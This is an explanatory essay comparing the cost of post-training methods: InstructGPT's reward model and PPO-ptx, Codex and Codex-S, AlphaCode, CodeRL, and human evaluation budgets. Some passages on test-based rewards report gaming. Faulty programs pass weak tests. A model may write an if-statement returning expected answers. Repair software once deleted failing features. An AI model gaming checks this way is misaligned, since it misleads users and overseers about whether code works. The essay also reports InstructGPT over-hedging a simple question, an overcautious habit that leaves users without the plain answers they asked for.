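The second dataset was used to train the reward model. It had 33,207 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst.

Ranking K outputs gives a comparison for every pair, or K(K − 1)/2 comparisons in total, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36. The whole set therefore gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped. Ranking also requires much less reading, since a contractor reads nine texts to rank nine outputs but would read 72 to compare the 36 pairs separately.

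The 36 comparisons carry less information than 36 independent ones, however, because a contractor who misjudges one output of nine may get eight pairs wrong. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each output could contribute to up to eight separate updates. The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging the pairwise loss over them. This also saved compute, since the model had to process each output only once.

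OpenAI used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size. One with 175 billion might have predicted the raters' choices better, but its training was less stable. This was a problem because OpenAI also used a copy of the reward model as the starting point for the value function, a network PPO needs to estimate how much reward an unfinished output is likely to earn. The smaller reward model also limited the number of parameters needed for reinforcement learning. For the largest InstructGPT, this stage already involved two networks of 175 billion parameters, the policy and the earlier model that the KL penalty compares it with. A reward model and a value function of 6 billion each added 12 billion parameters to those 350 billion, while full-sized versions would have added another 350 billion. In preliminary experiments, the smaller versions led to policies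 that were just as strong.

OpenAI started this reward model from a version of GPT-3 that it had trained on nine public academic datasets. It chose that version mostly for historical reasons, and other starting points gave similar results.

### InstructGPT: reinforcement learning and the alignment tax

PPO used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels. In 256,000 episodes, the policy generated about eight outputs per prompt, and the reward model scored each one.

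The policy got better at pleasing raters but worse at several academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an alignment tax, meaning a drawback of making a model do what people want. They worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to keep using unaligned models.

Their repair was to go on pretraining a little during reinforcement learning. The resulting method, PPO-ptx, adds a term to the objective:

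average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

R is the reward with its KL penalty, as before, and the new term is the ordinary pretraining objective on text from GPT-3's original data. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every episode. Here are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
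|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

(F1 and BLEU measure how closely the words of an output match a reference answer.)

The mixing recovered everything PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of the loss on DROP and translation, and raters liked the outputs about as much as before. It recovered less when the prompts had no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3's score of 27.5 on DROP fell to 13.1 after PPO and came back only to 15.2 with the mixing. The SFT model scored 15.8, so most of that loss may have come from the demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning.

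OpenAI tested a seemingly simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, on its smallest model. Raising the penalty to as much as 100 times its usual strength never fully restored the academic scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

The repair may have used more compute than the reinforcement learning itself. Eight examples per episode add up to about two million pieces of pretraining text. If each filled the model's window of roughly 2,000 tokens, the usual rule for estimating training compute gives about 51 petaflop/s-days, most of the 60 that OpenAI reported for the whole run. This estimate is an inference, and it would be proportionally lower if the texts were shorter.

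### Under 2% of the compute, and what that leaves out

InstructGPT's 4.9 petaflop/s-days of supervised fine-tuning and 60 of PPO-ptx were about 0.13% and 1.6% of GPT-3's 3,640.

| | FLAN | T0 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 137 billion | 11 billion | 175 billion |
| Source of answers | Public datasets | Public datasets | Contractors |
| Main new human work | About 620 templates | 2,073 prompts in the full collection | 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 rankings |
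| Compute for the finished model | 60 hours on 128 TPU cores | 27 hours on 512 TPU cores | 64.9 petaflop/s-days |
| Share of pretraining | Under 2% of steps | About 2.6% of core-hours | About 1.8% of operations |

The two routes look similar by this measure, but it covers only the compute for finished models. In *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, Türkoğlu (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures do not give the full cost of post-training because they leave out label collection.

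Contractors ranked outputs for about 51,000 prompts, including the validation set. With four to nine outputs per prompt, they read between 200,000 and 460,000 outputs. Before ranking the outputs, they also scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. At one minute per output, which is probably too fast, this would take 3,400 to 7,700 hours, not counting the time spent writing demonstrations and evaluating finished models.

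The figure of 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute also leaves out staff time and trial runs. The paper has 20 authors and came out more than a year after the first beta models. OpenAI tried five learning rates for its largest supervised model alone. If its experiments had multiplied the compute tenfold, as BigScience's did, the total would have been nearer 18%, though there is no evidence that they did.

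### What the raters preferred

Contractors preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Some of that gap came from GPT-3's need for careful prompting. When OpenAI began GPT-3's prompts with worked examples to help it follow instructions, the preference for InstructGPT fell to 71%. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

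Ouyang and colleagues reasoned that if post-training does more for users than a hundredfold increase in size, a lab should get more from spending on the alignment of existing models than on training larger ones, at least for tasks like those of OpenAI's customers. The compute figures strongly support this. It is less certain that the conclusion would hold if all costs, including wages, were counted, though the money needed for a hundredfold increase in size would cover a lot of wages.

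The training also carried over to requests that the contractors had hardly covered. About 96% of the data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages, although it sometimes answered in English. It could also answer questions about code. This matters because no lab could pay people to supervise every task.

InstructGPT also picked up some of its raters' habits. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned to hedge because the instructions told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

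### Was the comparison with public data fair?

OpenAI also trained two versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on FLAN's data and one on T0's. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

These two figures reflect two differences at once, because InstructGPT had both paid data and reinforcement learning. A comparison with OpenAI's supervised model, which was trained only on the demonstrations, is a better test of the data. The FLAN version won about 30% of comparisons against that model, and the T0 version won about 27%. Each had trained on about 900,000 public examples, seventy times the number of demonstrations. The paper describes the public-data models as "slightly worse" than the supervised one, which seems to understate the gap.

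OpenAI thought this was partly because academics build datasets around tasks they can score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of its customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up 57%. A model could learn little from the public datasets of the time about writing an advertisement or suggesting ten ideas for a story. OpenAI also thought that academic datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those from real users.

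There are good reasons to discount the size of the win. The test prompts came from people who were using an earlier InstructGPT model, and the judges were the contractors whose preferences had trained the new one. OpenAI made sure that no customer's prompts were used in both training and testing, but both groups of customers came from the same waitlist, which had begun with OpenAI employees' own contacts. OpenAI repeated the comparison with GPT-3 using raters who had produced no training data, and again using prompts written for the ordinary GPT-3, and the results barely changed. The published scores for the FLAN and T0 models, however, are on InstructGPT prompts. OpenAI also used its own reward model's scores to choose which versions of FLAN and T0 to test. This probably helped them on this test, but their designers had not been aiming for high scores from that reward model.

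The public data has improved since then. OpenAI tested the 2021 version of FLAN. A small model trained on the 2022 collection scored nearly nine points higher on MMLU than the same model trained on the 2021 version. Public data may also work better than human feedback for academic tests. Flan-PaLM made large gains on them, while InstructGPT remained below GPT-3 on several even after OpenAI tried to correct the losses. Longpre and colleagues argued that training on human feedback had improved performance on open-ended tasks but worsened it on traditional ones. They also cited Flan-PaLM as evidence that public data alone could make people rate a model's open-ended answers more highly. They thought it was still unknown how far a lab could get without paying for demonstrations or ratings.

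OpenAI's result is therefore strong evidence about what its own customers wanted and weaker evidence about instruction following in general. To answer the wider question, researchers needed to compare models built from the same base model on prompts from other sources.

### Open recipes used both

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on twelve instruction datasets, one at a time. They tested open-ended requests with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions from five sources outside OpenAI. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the win rate is the share it judged better than those of Davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

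| Training data | MMLU (%) | School maths problems (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | – | – |
| Flan 2022 (a sample of 100,000) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
| Open Assistant, which people wrote from scratch | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| ShareGPT, users' chats with AI models | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Mixture of human-written data | 50.2 | 38.5 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
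| The same, plus data from OpenAI's models | 49.3 | 40.5 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

The Flan data gave the best MMLU score of any dataset and the worst win rate on open-ended requests, while the Open Assistant data did nearly the opposite. These results confirmed both OpenAI's view that public academic data prepares a model poorly for open-ended requests and Google's view that it improves knowledge and reasoning.

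The win rates probably exaggerate the gap. Answers average 31 tokens in the Flan sample and 212 in Open Assistant, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences closely followed how many different tokens a model produced. Open Assistant also had a small advantage because 188 of the 805 instructions came from its own evaluation set. Even so, a difference of 3% against 58% is hard to explain by length alone. Türkoğlu reports a similar result from the work on QLoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves memory. In its chatbot tests, a model trained on 9,000 conversations did better than one trained on 450,000 examples of public instruction data.

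Wang's team then simply combined datasets. One mixture, of human-written data, contained the Flan sample, a set of worked reasoning problems, Open Assistant, and Dolly, another collection that people had written from scratch. A second mixture added ShareGPT and two sets of answers from OpenAI's models, and the LLaMA models trained on it were called Tülu. Tülu had the best average score of all, although models trained on ShareGPT alone still won more often on open-ended requests.

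Both camps had expected something like this. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the broadest instruction-following model would combine the two types of data, and Longpre's team thought human feedback would probably add to a foundation of public tasks. Neither had described how cheaply open projects would gain from the paid data. The answers in ShareGPT and similar sets came largely from models that companies had already trained with human feedback, so a team that trained on those answers got some of the benefit of the raters' work without hiring any raters.

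The choice of data also mattered less than the base model. Among models of about 7 billion parameters trained on the same Tülu mixture, average scores ranged from 22.2 for OPT, pretrained on 180 billion tokens, to 45.7 for LLaMA 2, pretrained on two trillion. Even the largest Tülu model, with 65 billion parameters, did not outperform ChatGPT.

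## How did training for code differ in cost from training for instructions?

Training for code took far more compute, relative to the size of the model, than training for instructions. It took almost no rater time, because the code was already public and a computer could test the results.

### Codex and its 159 gigabytes of Python

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built Codex. In May 2020, OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public software repositories on GitHub. It removed duplicates, very large files and probably auto-generated files, which left 159 gigabytes. It then trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this code. A separate production version powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

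Training for code used the same objective as pretraining, predicting the next token. Nobody wrote demonstrations or ranked outputs for this stage, so the human work was mostly engineering. For example, Python marks the structure of a program with runs of spaces, which GPT-3's method of splitting text into tokens handled badly. Adding tokens for whole runs of spaces cut the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%, and the training compute fell in proportion.

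### Was it post-training at all?

Codex's training on code came after pretraining, and the Codex paper calls it fine-tuning, but it used roughly ten thousand times as much text as InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers also found, to their surprise, that starting from GPT-3 did not make the final model any better than starting from scratch, though training converged faster. They suspected that the code dataset was so large that the starting point hardly mattered. This fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation for the low cost of InstructGPT, which was that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has.

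Labs have never agreed on whether to call large-scale training on code "pre-training" or "fine-tuning". One of the Codex paper's own appendices calls the GitHub code the "pre-training dataset". DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses "pre-training" for training on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code and "fine-tuning" for a later stage on contest problems. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) describes Meta's Code Llama as a fine-tuned Llama 2, while *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Multilingual Code Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes Qwen2.5-Coder as "pretrained" on 5.5 trillion tokens, although it too started from a finished base model. Code Llama's developers found that, for a given budget, training a general model further on code beat training the same architecture on code alone. That fits OpenAI's result if the main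 benefit of starting from a general model is faster training.

Today most labs would probably call the first stage of Codex continued pretraining, or mid-training, a newer term for next-token training on selected data between pretraining and post-training. If that stage counts as post-training, code took more of OpenAI's documented post-training compute than instruction following did. If it counts as pretraining, the documented post-training for code consists only of a much smaller second stage.

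### Counting the programs that work

OpenAI needed a way to measure progress that did not depend on how closely a program resembled a reference solution. Two correct programs can look completely different, and one wrong character can break a program. When Chen and colleagues scored outputs with BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference text, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

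OpenAI checked generated programs by running them against unit tests. A unit test gives a function an input and checks its output, and a program counts as correct if it passes every test for the problem. Because generated code can be harmful as well as wrong, OpenAI had to build a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program could not damage the host computer or reach the network.

The measure they adopted, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs for a problem is correct. The simplest way to estimate it is to generate k programs and look, but the result varies a lot from one attempt to the next. The Codex team generated a larger number n for each problem (200 in their experiments), counted the c correct ones, and calculated:

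pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly chosen programs are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose that 20 of 200 programs are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 180/200, or 0.10. For k = 10, the chance of drawing ten failures in a row is 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191, or about 0.34, so pass@10 is about 0.66. The formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Calculating 1 − 0.9¹⁰ from the success rate of 0.10 gives a similar result here, 0.65, but that method is too low on average, and the error is worse when n is not much larger than k.

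The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 that the researchers had written by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote new problems because GitHub already held many solutions to contest problems, and Codex had been trained on much of GitHub. This took skilled work, but OpenAI only had to do it once, and other labs could then use the set for free.

| Model | Method | HumanEval problems solved |
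|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 12 billion parameters | One program | 0% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | One program | 11.6% |
| Codex, 300 million | One program | 13.2% |
| Codex, 12 billion | One program | 28.8% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | One program | 37.7% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | The most confident of 100 | 44.5% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | Any of 100 that passes the tests | 77.5% |

GPT-J, an open model, was trained on data that was 8% GitHub code. A Codex model with one-twentieth as many parameters did slightly better, so the choice of data could make up for a large difference in size.

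The jump to 77.5% comes from problems that the model solves only occasionally. One HumanEval problem is to undo a function that rotates the letters of a text in groups of three. The largest Codex model solved it about once in 200 attempts. At that rate, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of including a correct program, which the tests can identify. A programmer using autocomplete usually has no tests ready, so a product's success rate would be closer to the 44.5% that OpenAI got by choosing the program whose tokens had the highest average log probability.

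### Codex-S: exercises from contests and software projects

Codex was first trained on GitHub files, which include configuration, scripts and stored data as well as functions that match a description. OpenAI suspected that the mismatch between these files and the task of writing functions from descriptions was holding Codex back, so it built a second training set of descriptions paired with correct functions. Training on this set produced Codex-S, where the S stands for supervised.

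About 10,000 problems came from programming contests and interview-preparation sites. These sites mark submissions with hidden tests, so the researchers built their own tests from the examples in each problem statement, or submitted wrong answers to extract more test cases. About 40,000 more problems came from open-source projects that run tests automatically whenever someone changes the code. The team ran those tests and recorded the inputs and outputs of every function called, which could then serve as unit tests for that function. Millions of functions were available, but many did not take inputs and return outputs, or handled data that the team could not save and reload elsewhere.

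Some of these 50,000 problems were bad. A vague description can lead a model to write a reasonable function that fails the tests. OpenAI had Codex write 100 programs for each problem and discarded the problem if none passed. It repeated the check several times to catch functions that gave different results on different runs.

That is about five million programs to write and run. At 300 tokens each, a model would have needed about 0.4 petaflop/s-days to write them, counting two operations per parameter per generated token. A person spending one minute on each program would have needed more than 83,000 hours, more than ten times the upper estimate for all of InstructGPT's ranking. Both figures are inferences, but even if either is off by several times, no lab would have paid people to do this.

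Codex-S solved more problems than Codex at every model size, by an average of 6.5 percentage points with one attempt and 15.1 with 100. The filter probably explains part of this gain, but it also removed every problem that Codex could not solve in 100 attempts. The training set therefore contained none of the hardest problems, even those with a correct published solution.

### Comparing the compute

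The Codex paper reports that training the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 took "hundreds" of petaflop/s-days of compute, and that turning it into Codex took a similar amount.

The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a lower figure for code training. With 12 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, it gives 7.2 × 10^21 operations, or about 83 petaflop/s-days. For the original model, trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, it gives 250 petaflop/s-days, which agrees with "hundreds". "Similar" may be a loose description of one-third, or the sentence may cover more than the final run. The safest estimate of the compute used for code training is 83 petaflop/s-days for one clean run, with a few hundred as the upper end.

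| | Codex | Codex-S, added stage | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 billion | 12 billion | 175 billion |
| Main data | 100 billion tokens of public code | Up to 50,000 problems with solutions | 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 rankings |
| Compute in petaflop/s-days | 83 by the rule, "hundreds" in the paper | Under 8.3 by the rule | 64.9 |
| Share of the base model's pretraining | One-third by the rule, about equal in the paper | Under 3.3% | 1.8% |
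| Source of the verdict on quality | None | Unit tests | Contractors |

(Codex-S trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, which sets the upper limit in its column.)

Even by the lower estimate, training Codex took more compute than the 60 petaflop/s-days of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, though the model was about one-fifteenth the size. Per parameter, it took about 20 times as much. Training a model with 175 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens would have taken about 1,200 petaflop/s-days. This may be one reason the largest Codex model in the paper had only 12 billion parameters, though Chen and colleagues do not say so.

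Codex cost a lot to train because it was trained on an enormous amount of text, while InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used only a few hundred thousand short episodes. This comparison can't show which project was better value, because Codex learned to write programs it could not write before, while InstructGPT learned to use its existing abilities on request. The comparison also leaves out wages for both projects.

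Codex-S is the closer match to InstructGPT because it also learned from answers to stated requests, and its fine-tuning compute was of the same order of magnitude relative to pretraining. The clearest difference in cost was that programmers had already written the solutions used to train Codex-S, and a computer checked them.

Training for code could also take little compute in absolute terms. By the same rule, the 300-million-parameter Codex needed about two petaflop/s-days, less than half of what InstructGPT's supervised stage took. It solved 13% of HumanEval problems, while every GPT-3 model scored close to zero.

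### AlphaCode: tests for choosing an answer

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, used test results on a much larger scale. Contest organisers judge entries with hidden tests. After training on GitHub code, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 13,328 past problems with an average of more than 900 submissions each. The contest sites had already marked each of these programs, over 12 million in total, as right or wrong.

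The incorrect submissions were useful too. During training, each problem's description included a line marking the solution that followed as correct or incorrect. When the model had to solve a new problem, that line always marked the solution as correct. The model could therefore learn from failed programs without imitating them by default.

To answer a problem, AlphaCode went through several steps:

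1. It generated up to millions of programs, half in Python and half in C++, with randomly chosen hints about difficulty and technique to keep them varied.
2. It ran them on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99% of the total.
3. It ran the survivors on extra inputs, written by a second model, and grouped together programs that gave the same outputs.
4. It submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

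Grouping the programs saved attempts because thousands of programs that look different may do the same thing. Starting with the largest groups helped because correct programs give the same outputs, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways.

The best system solved 34.2% of new problems with ten submissions per problem. It ranked in the top 54.3% on average, about level with the median contestant, in simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests that each had more than 5,000 participants. None of its programs passed the example tests for roughly one problem in ten.

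This is best-of-n sampling, as in WebGPT, but with tests in place of the reward model. Both methods shift compute from training to use. If a program averages 300 tokens, generating a million programs with AlphaCode's 41-billion-parameter model takes about 0.3 petaflop/s-days. By that rough estimate, solving a little over 200 contest problems with a million programs each would use as much compute as all of InstructGPT's post-training. Chen and colleagues had already warned that generating code could eventually take much more compute than training Codex had.

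### CodeRL: tests as a reward

AlphaCode used tests to pick among finished programs. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, used them during training as a checkable reward. Their team at Salesforce Research took CodeT5, a code model that they had expanded to 770 million parameters, had it write programs for practice problems, and scored each one:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
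| It compiles but crashes | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

These rewards are negative for nearly everything a weak model writes, so training on them directly teaches it little. CodeRL therefore subtracted the reward of a baseline program, which the model writes by always choosing the most probable next token. If the baseline does not compile (−1.0) and a sampled program runs but fails a test (−0.3), the sample's net reward is −0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7. Training then makes the sampled program more probable, although it is still wrong.

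A second difficulty was that one misplaced space can break a twenty-line program, and a single reward at the end doesn't show where the error is. Le and colleagues trained a smaller model, the critic, to predict which of the four results a program would get. They used its predictions at each token to weight some parts of the program more than others. The critic's training data came from test results, so they needed no raters for it. They also kept training the main model on correct solutions, with the same weight as the reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

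On APPS, a set of problems from coding websites, CodeRL solved 2.7% with one attempt per problem and 21% with a thousand. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the APPS solutions by imitation alone, solved 1.8% and 17.6%. Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 0.9% and 7.9%, but it is less comparable because it had not trained on APPS. CodeRL also used tests to repair and rewrite its programs while answering, so not all of its gain over GPT-J came from reinforcement learning.

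Checkable rewards were of limited practical use at the time because a model can learn from a reward for passing every test only if it sometimes passes. On the hardest APPS problems, even CodeRL succeeded less than 1% of the time with one attempt. Labs therefore needed a good code model before training it on test results could help much, and building that model took most of the compute. The Salesforce team spent 21 days on 16 GPUs pretraining CodeT5, compared with about 30 hours on one GPU for the imitation stage that prepared it for reinforcement learning.

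### What the tests missed

A faulty program can pass a set of tests, because the tests cover only some of the inputs it might receive. For each of several datasets, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. They judged 30% of these programs wrong on HumanEval and 60% on APPS. The models had 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 10,000 on APPS, so these rates do not apply directly to single-attempt scores. More attempts make it more likely that a faulty program will pass, so Codex-S's multi-attempt score of 77.5% is less reliable than its single-attempt score of 37.7%.

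The same weakness affects training. CodeRL's rewards came from APPS tests, so it probably rewarded some incorrect programs. Le and colleagues noted that on MBPP, a simpler benchmark that includes its tests in the prompt, a model might occasionally write an if-statement that returns the expected answers. Earlier software that repaired programs by trial and error had the same problem. Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that most of its proposed repairs had passed weak tests by deleting the feature that failed.

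Improving the tests mostly took computer time. DeepMind altered existing test inputs at random, ran 30 correct solutions on each new input, and kept the input if all 30 gave the same output. This and the removal of poorly tested problems reduced the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. Even then, 46% of passing programs were either wrong or too slow for the contest. The method also requires many correct solutions, which a new customer request doesn't come with.

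Some of Codex's faults came from imitation. To see how Codex responded to bad code, OpenAI's researchers wrote solutions to 30 HumanEval problems with subtle mistakes of the kind programmers often make, such as a loop that stops one step too early. They put three solved examples at the start of each prompt, either all correct or all faulty, and asked for a solution to a different problem. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

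The paper treats this as misalignment. The model's results with good examples showed that it could write better code, but it had learned to continue a file in whatever style the file began. The faulty examples may merely have confused the model, though the researchers thought this unlikely because GitHub is full of similar mistakes. Training larger models in the same way would have made the problem worse, so OpenAI suggested RLHF as one remedy, with raters using automated tests to help them judge the code.

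Tests also leave out much of what people want from code. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) warns that scores based on running programs depend heavily on the quality of the tests, and that automatic measures cannot fully assess the quality of code. A program can pass every test and still be unreadable, or solve a slightly different problem from the one the user had in mind. When OpenAI trained a version of Codex to describe code in English, it had to grade the descriptions by hand. For qualities that tests could not measure, labs still needed the methods they had developed for instructions.

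### Code beneath the instructions

OpenAI's next models combined the two lines of work. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) summarises the company's documentation, which traces the models as follows:

| Model | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised training on demonstrations and on model outputs that raters gave 7 out of 7 |
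| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Natural language and billions of lines of public code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | The same supervised method as text-davinci-001 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | PPO, with a reward model trained on human comparisons |

*Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), citing OpenAI's model index as of January 2023, gives the same order from code-davinci-002 onwards. The most capable Codex model had become the base for OpenAI's instruction models. It was also much better at code than the model in the 2021 paper, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists it at 47% on HumanEval with one attempt, compared with 28.8% for the earlier model.

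AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before it released ChatGPT, and that the company described the series as trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI said in its ChatGPT announcement that it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022.

This history makes it harder to credit the improvement to any one method. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had the same kind of supervised training but different base models, so a comparison between them measures the effect of the new base as well as any new demonstrations. Including code in the base model also moved its compute into pretraining, and every later instruction model could benefit without repeating that training.

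OpenAI may have wanted code for more than programming. According to Semafor's *Inside Turing, the company gathering human data for every major AI company*, OpenAI had found that adding code to GPT-3's training data improved the model's reasoning. The article describes no experiment, and it centres on Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of a company that sells such data. The documentation shows that OpenAI built its instruction models on code, but not how much the code helped them follow instructions.

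### Hiring programmers

Siddharth told Semafor that he went to OpenAI in early 2022 to offer contract software engineers from his staffing firm, Turing. The researchers he met instead asked whether he could assemble a large group of programmers to complete specific software tasks, producing data to train GPT-4. A former OpenAI employee told Semafor that Turing's work had also been important for ChatGPT.

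By January 2023, OpenAI had hired many more contractors than the 40 or so who worked on InstructGPT. Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023) reported that the company had taken on about 1,000 in six months, mainly in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Around 40% were programmers, or roughly 400 people, when OpenAI had 375 employees. The numbers came from unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment.

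A developer in South America described the unpaid five-hour test he took for the job. For each problem, he had to explain in written English how he would approach it and then write the solution. If he found a bug, he had to say what was wrong and how to correct it, instead of just fixing it. He thought OpenAI wanted a step-by-step record of how a person thinks through a problem.

GitHub has plenty of finished code but far fewer records of developers explaining their programs. Unit tests could check the programs, but labs still had to pay programmers to write the explanations.

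## How did the cost of human evaluation affect the choice of methods?

To measure how well Codex wrote programs, Chen and colleagues generated 200 for each of the 164 HumanEval problems, 32,800 in all, and ran unit tests on them automatically. They also trained a model called Codex-D for the reverse task of writing docstrings, the short English descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. No test could check a docstring, so the researchers graded docstrings by hand, accepting one only if it described its function accurately and could not describe a different one. This took so long that they graded only 10 per problem, or 1,640 in all.

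With only ten docstrings per problem, the team could not measure how often Codex-D would succeed within a hundred attempts. They also graded only one size of Codex-D at one sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the outputs are. With unit tests, they had compared eight sizes of Codex and searched for the best temperature. Codex-D got 20.3% of its docstrings right, and at least one of the ten was right for 46.5% of problems. Codex-S, writing programs at the same temperature, scored 32.2% and 59.5% on the same measures.

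### How many comparisons does a lab need?

Suppose a lab changes its training method and wants to know whether people prefer the new model to the old one. Even if the two are equally good, the new model may win 53 of 100 comparisons by luck. Researchers usually want a sample large enough to find a difference between equal models only 5% of the time (5% significance) and to detect a real improvement of a given size 80% of the time (80% power). If the new model's true win rate is p, the number of comparisons they need is:

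n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. Halving the improvement over a 50% win rate quadruples the number of comparisons needed. For a win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.95 and the bottom is 0.0025, so the lab needs about 780 comparisons. For a win rate of 52%, the bottom is 0.0004 and the lab needs about 4,900.

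At an illustrative price of $1.30 each, those comparisons would cost about $1,000 and $6,400 for one pair of models. Real prices vary widely. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to judge one model on 805 instructions, or about $0.30 per comparison. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used Google Cloud's list prices to estimate a cost of $0.67 for comparing two summaries. The host of the Latent Space podcast episode *RLHF 201* used a round figure of $10 for one piece of human data.

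| Price per comparison | To detect a 55% win rate | To detect a 52% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $230 | $1,500 |
| $0.67 | $520 | $3,300 |
| $1.30 | $1,000 | $6,400 |
| $10 | $7,800 | $49,000 |

These sums are small next to the cost of training a large model, but a lab has to pay them again for every change it wants to test. A post-training recipe has many settings, such as the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and the mix of data. Testing 20 changes that might each raise the win rate by two points would take 98,000 comparisons and cost about $127,000 at $1.30 each. Even if none of the changes did anything, on average one of the 20 would appear to make a difference. Each change would also take 163 hours to test, at two minutes for each of its 4,900 comparisons.

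A lab that relies on human evaluators therefore has good reason to test a few large changes with them and settle small ones another way. This is an inference from the arithmetic, because labs do not publish lists of the experiments they chose not to run.

Even a full evaluation may not show which of two methods is better. Dubois and colleagues had people compare the outputs of most of their models with those of OpenAI's Davinci-003 on the same 805 instructions. A model trained with PPO won 55.1% of the time, and best-of-1024 sampling won 50.7%. The standard errors were 1.7 and 1.8 points, so the gap is not significant at the 5% level if the two results are independent. With a shared baseline like Davinci-003, a lab doesn't have to compare every new model with all the earlier ones. But because chance affects both win rates, the lab needs about twice as many comparisons per model to detect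 the same gap as it would if it compared the two models directly.

### How OpenAI economised on InstructGPT's raters

Ouyang and colleagues had a single rater judge most comparisons, the only labor-saving step for which they cite cost. Raters agreed about 73% of the time, so a second rater would have disagreed in about a quarter of cases. The team also had raters rank several outputs at once, but gave speed as the reason.

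OpenAI chose the final version of the supervised model using reward model scores instead of asking people to compare the candidates. It also used these scores to choose the introductory text that helped GPT-3 follow instructions, after two researchers had each spent an hour looking for good wording. The paper gives no reason for this choice, but cost probably mattered. Comparing five candidates with one another means ten pairs, and detecting a win rate of 55% takes 780 comparisons per pair, or 7,800 in total.

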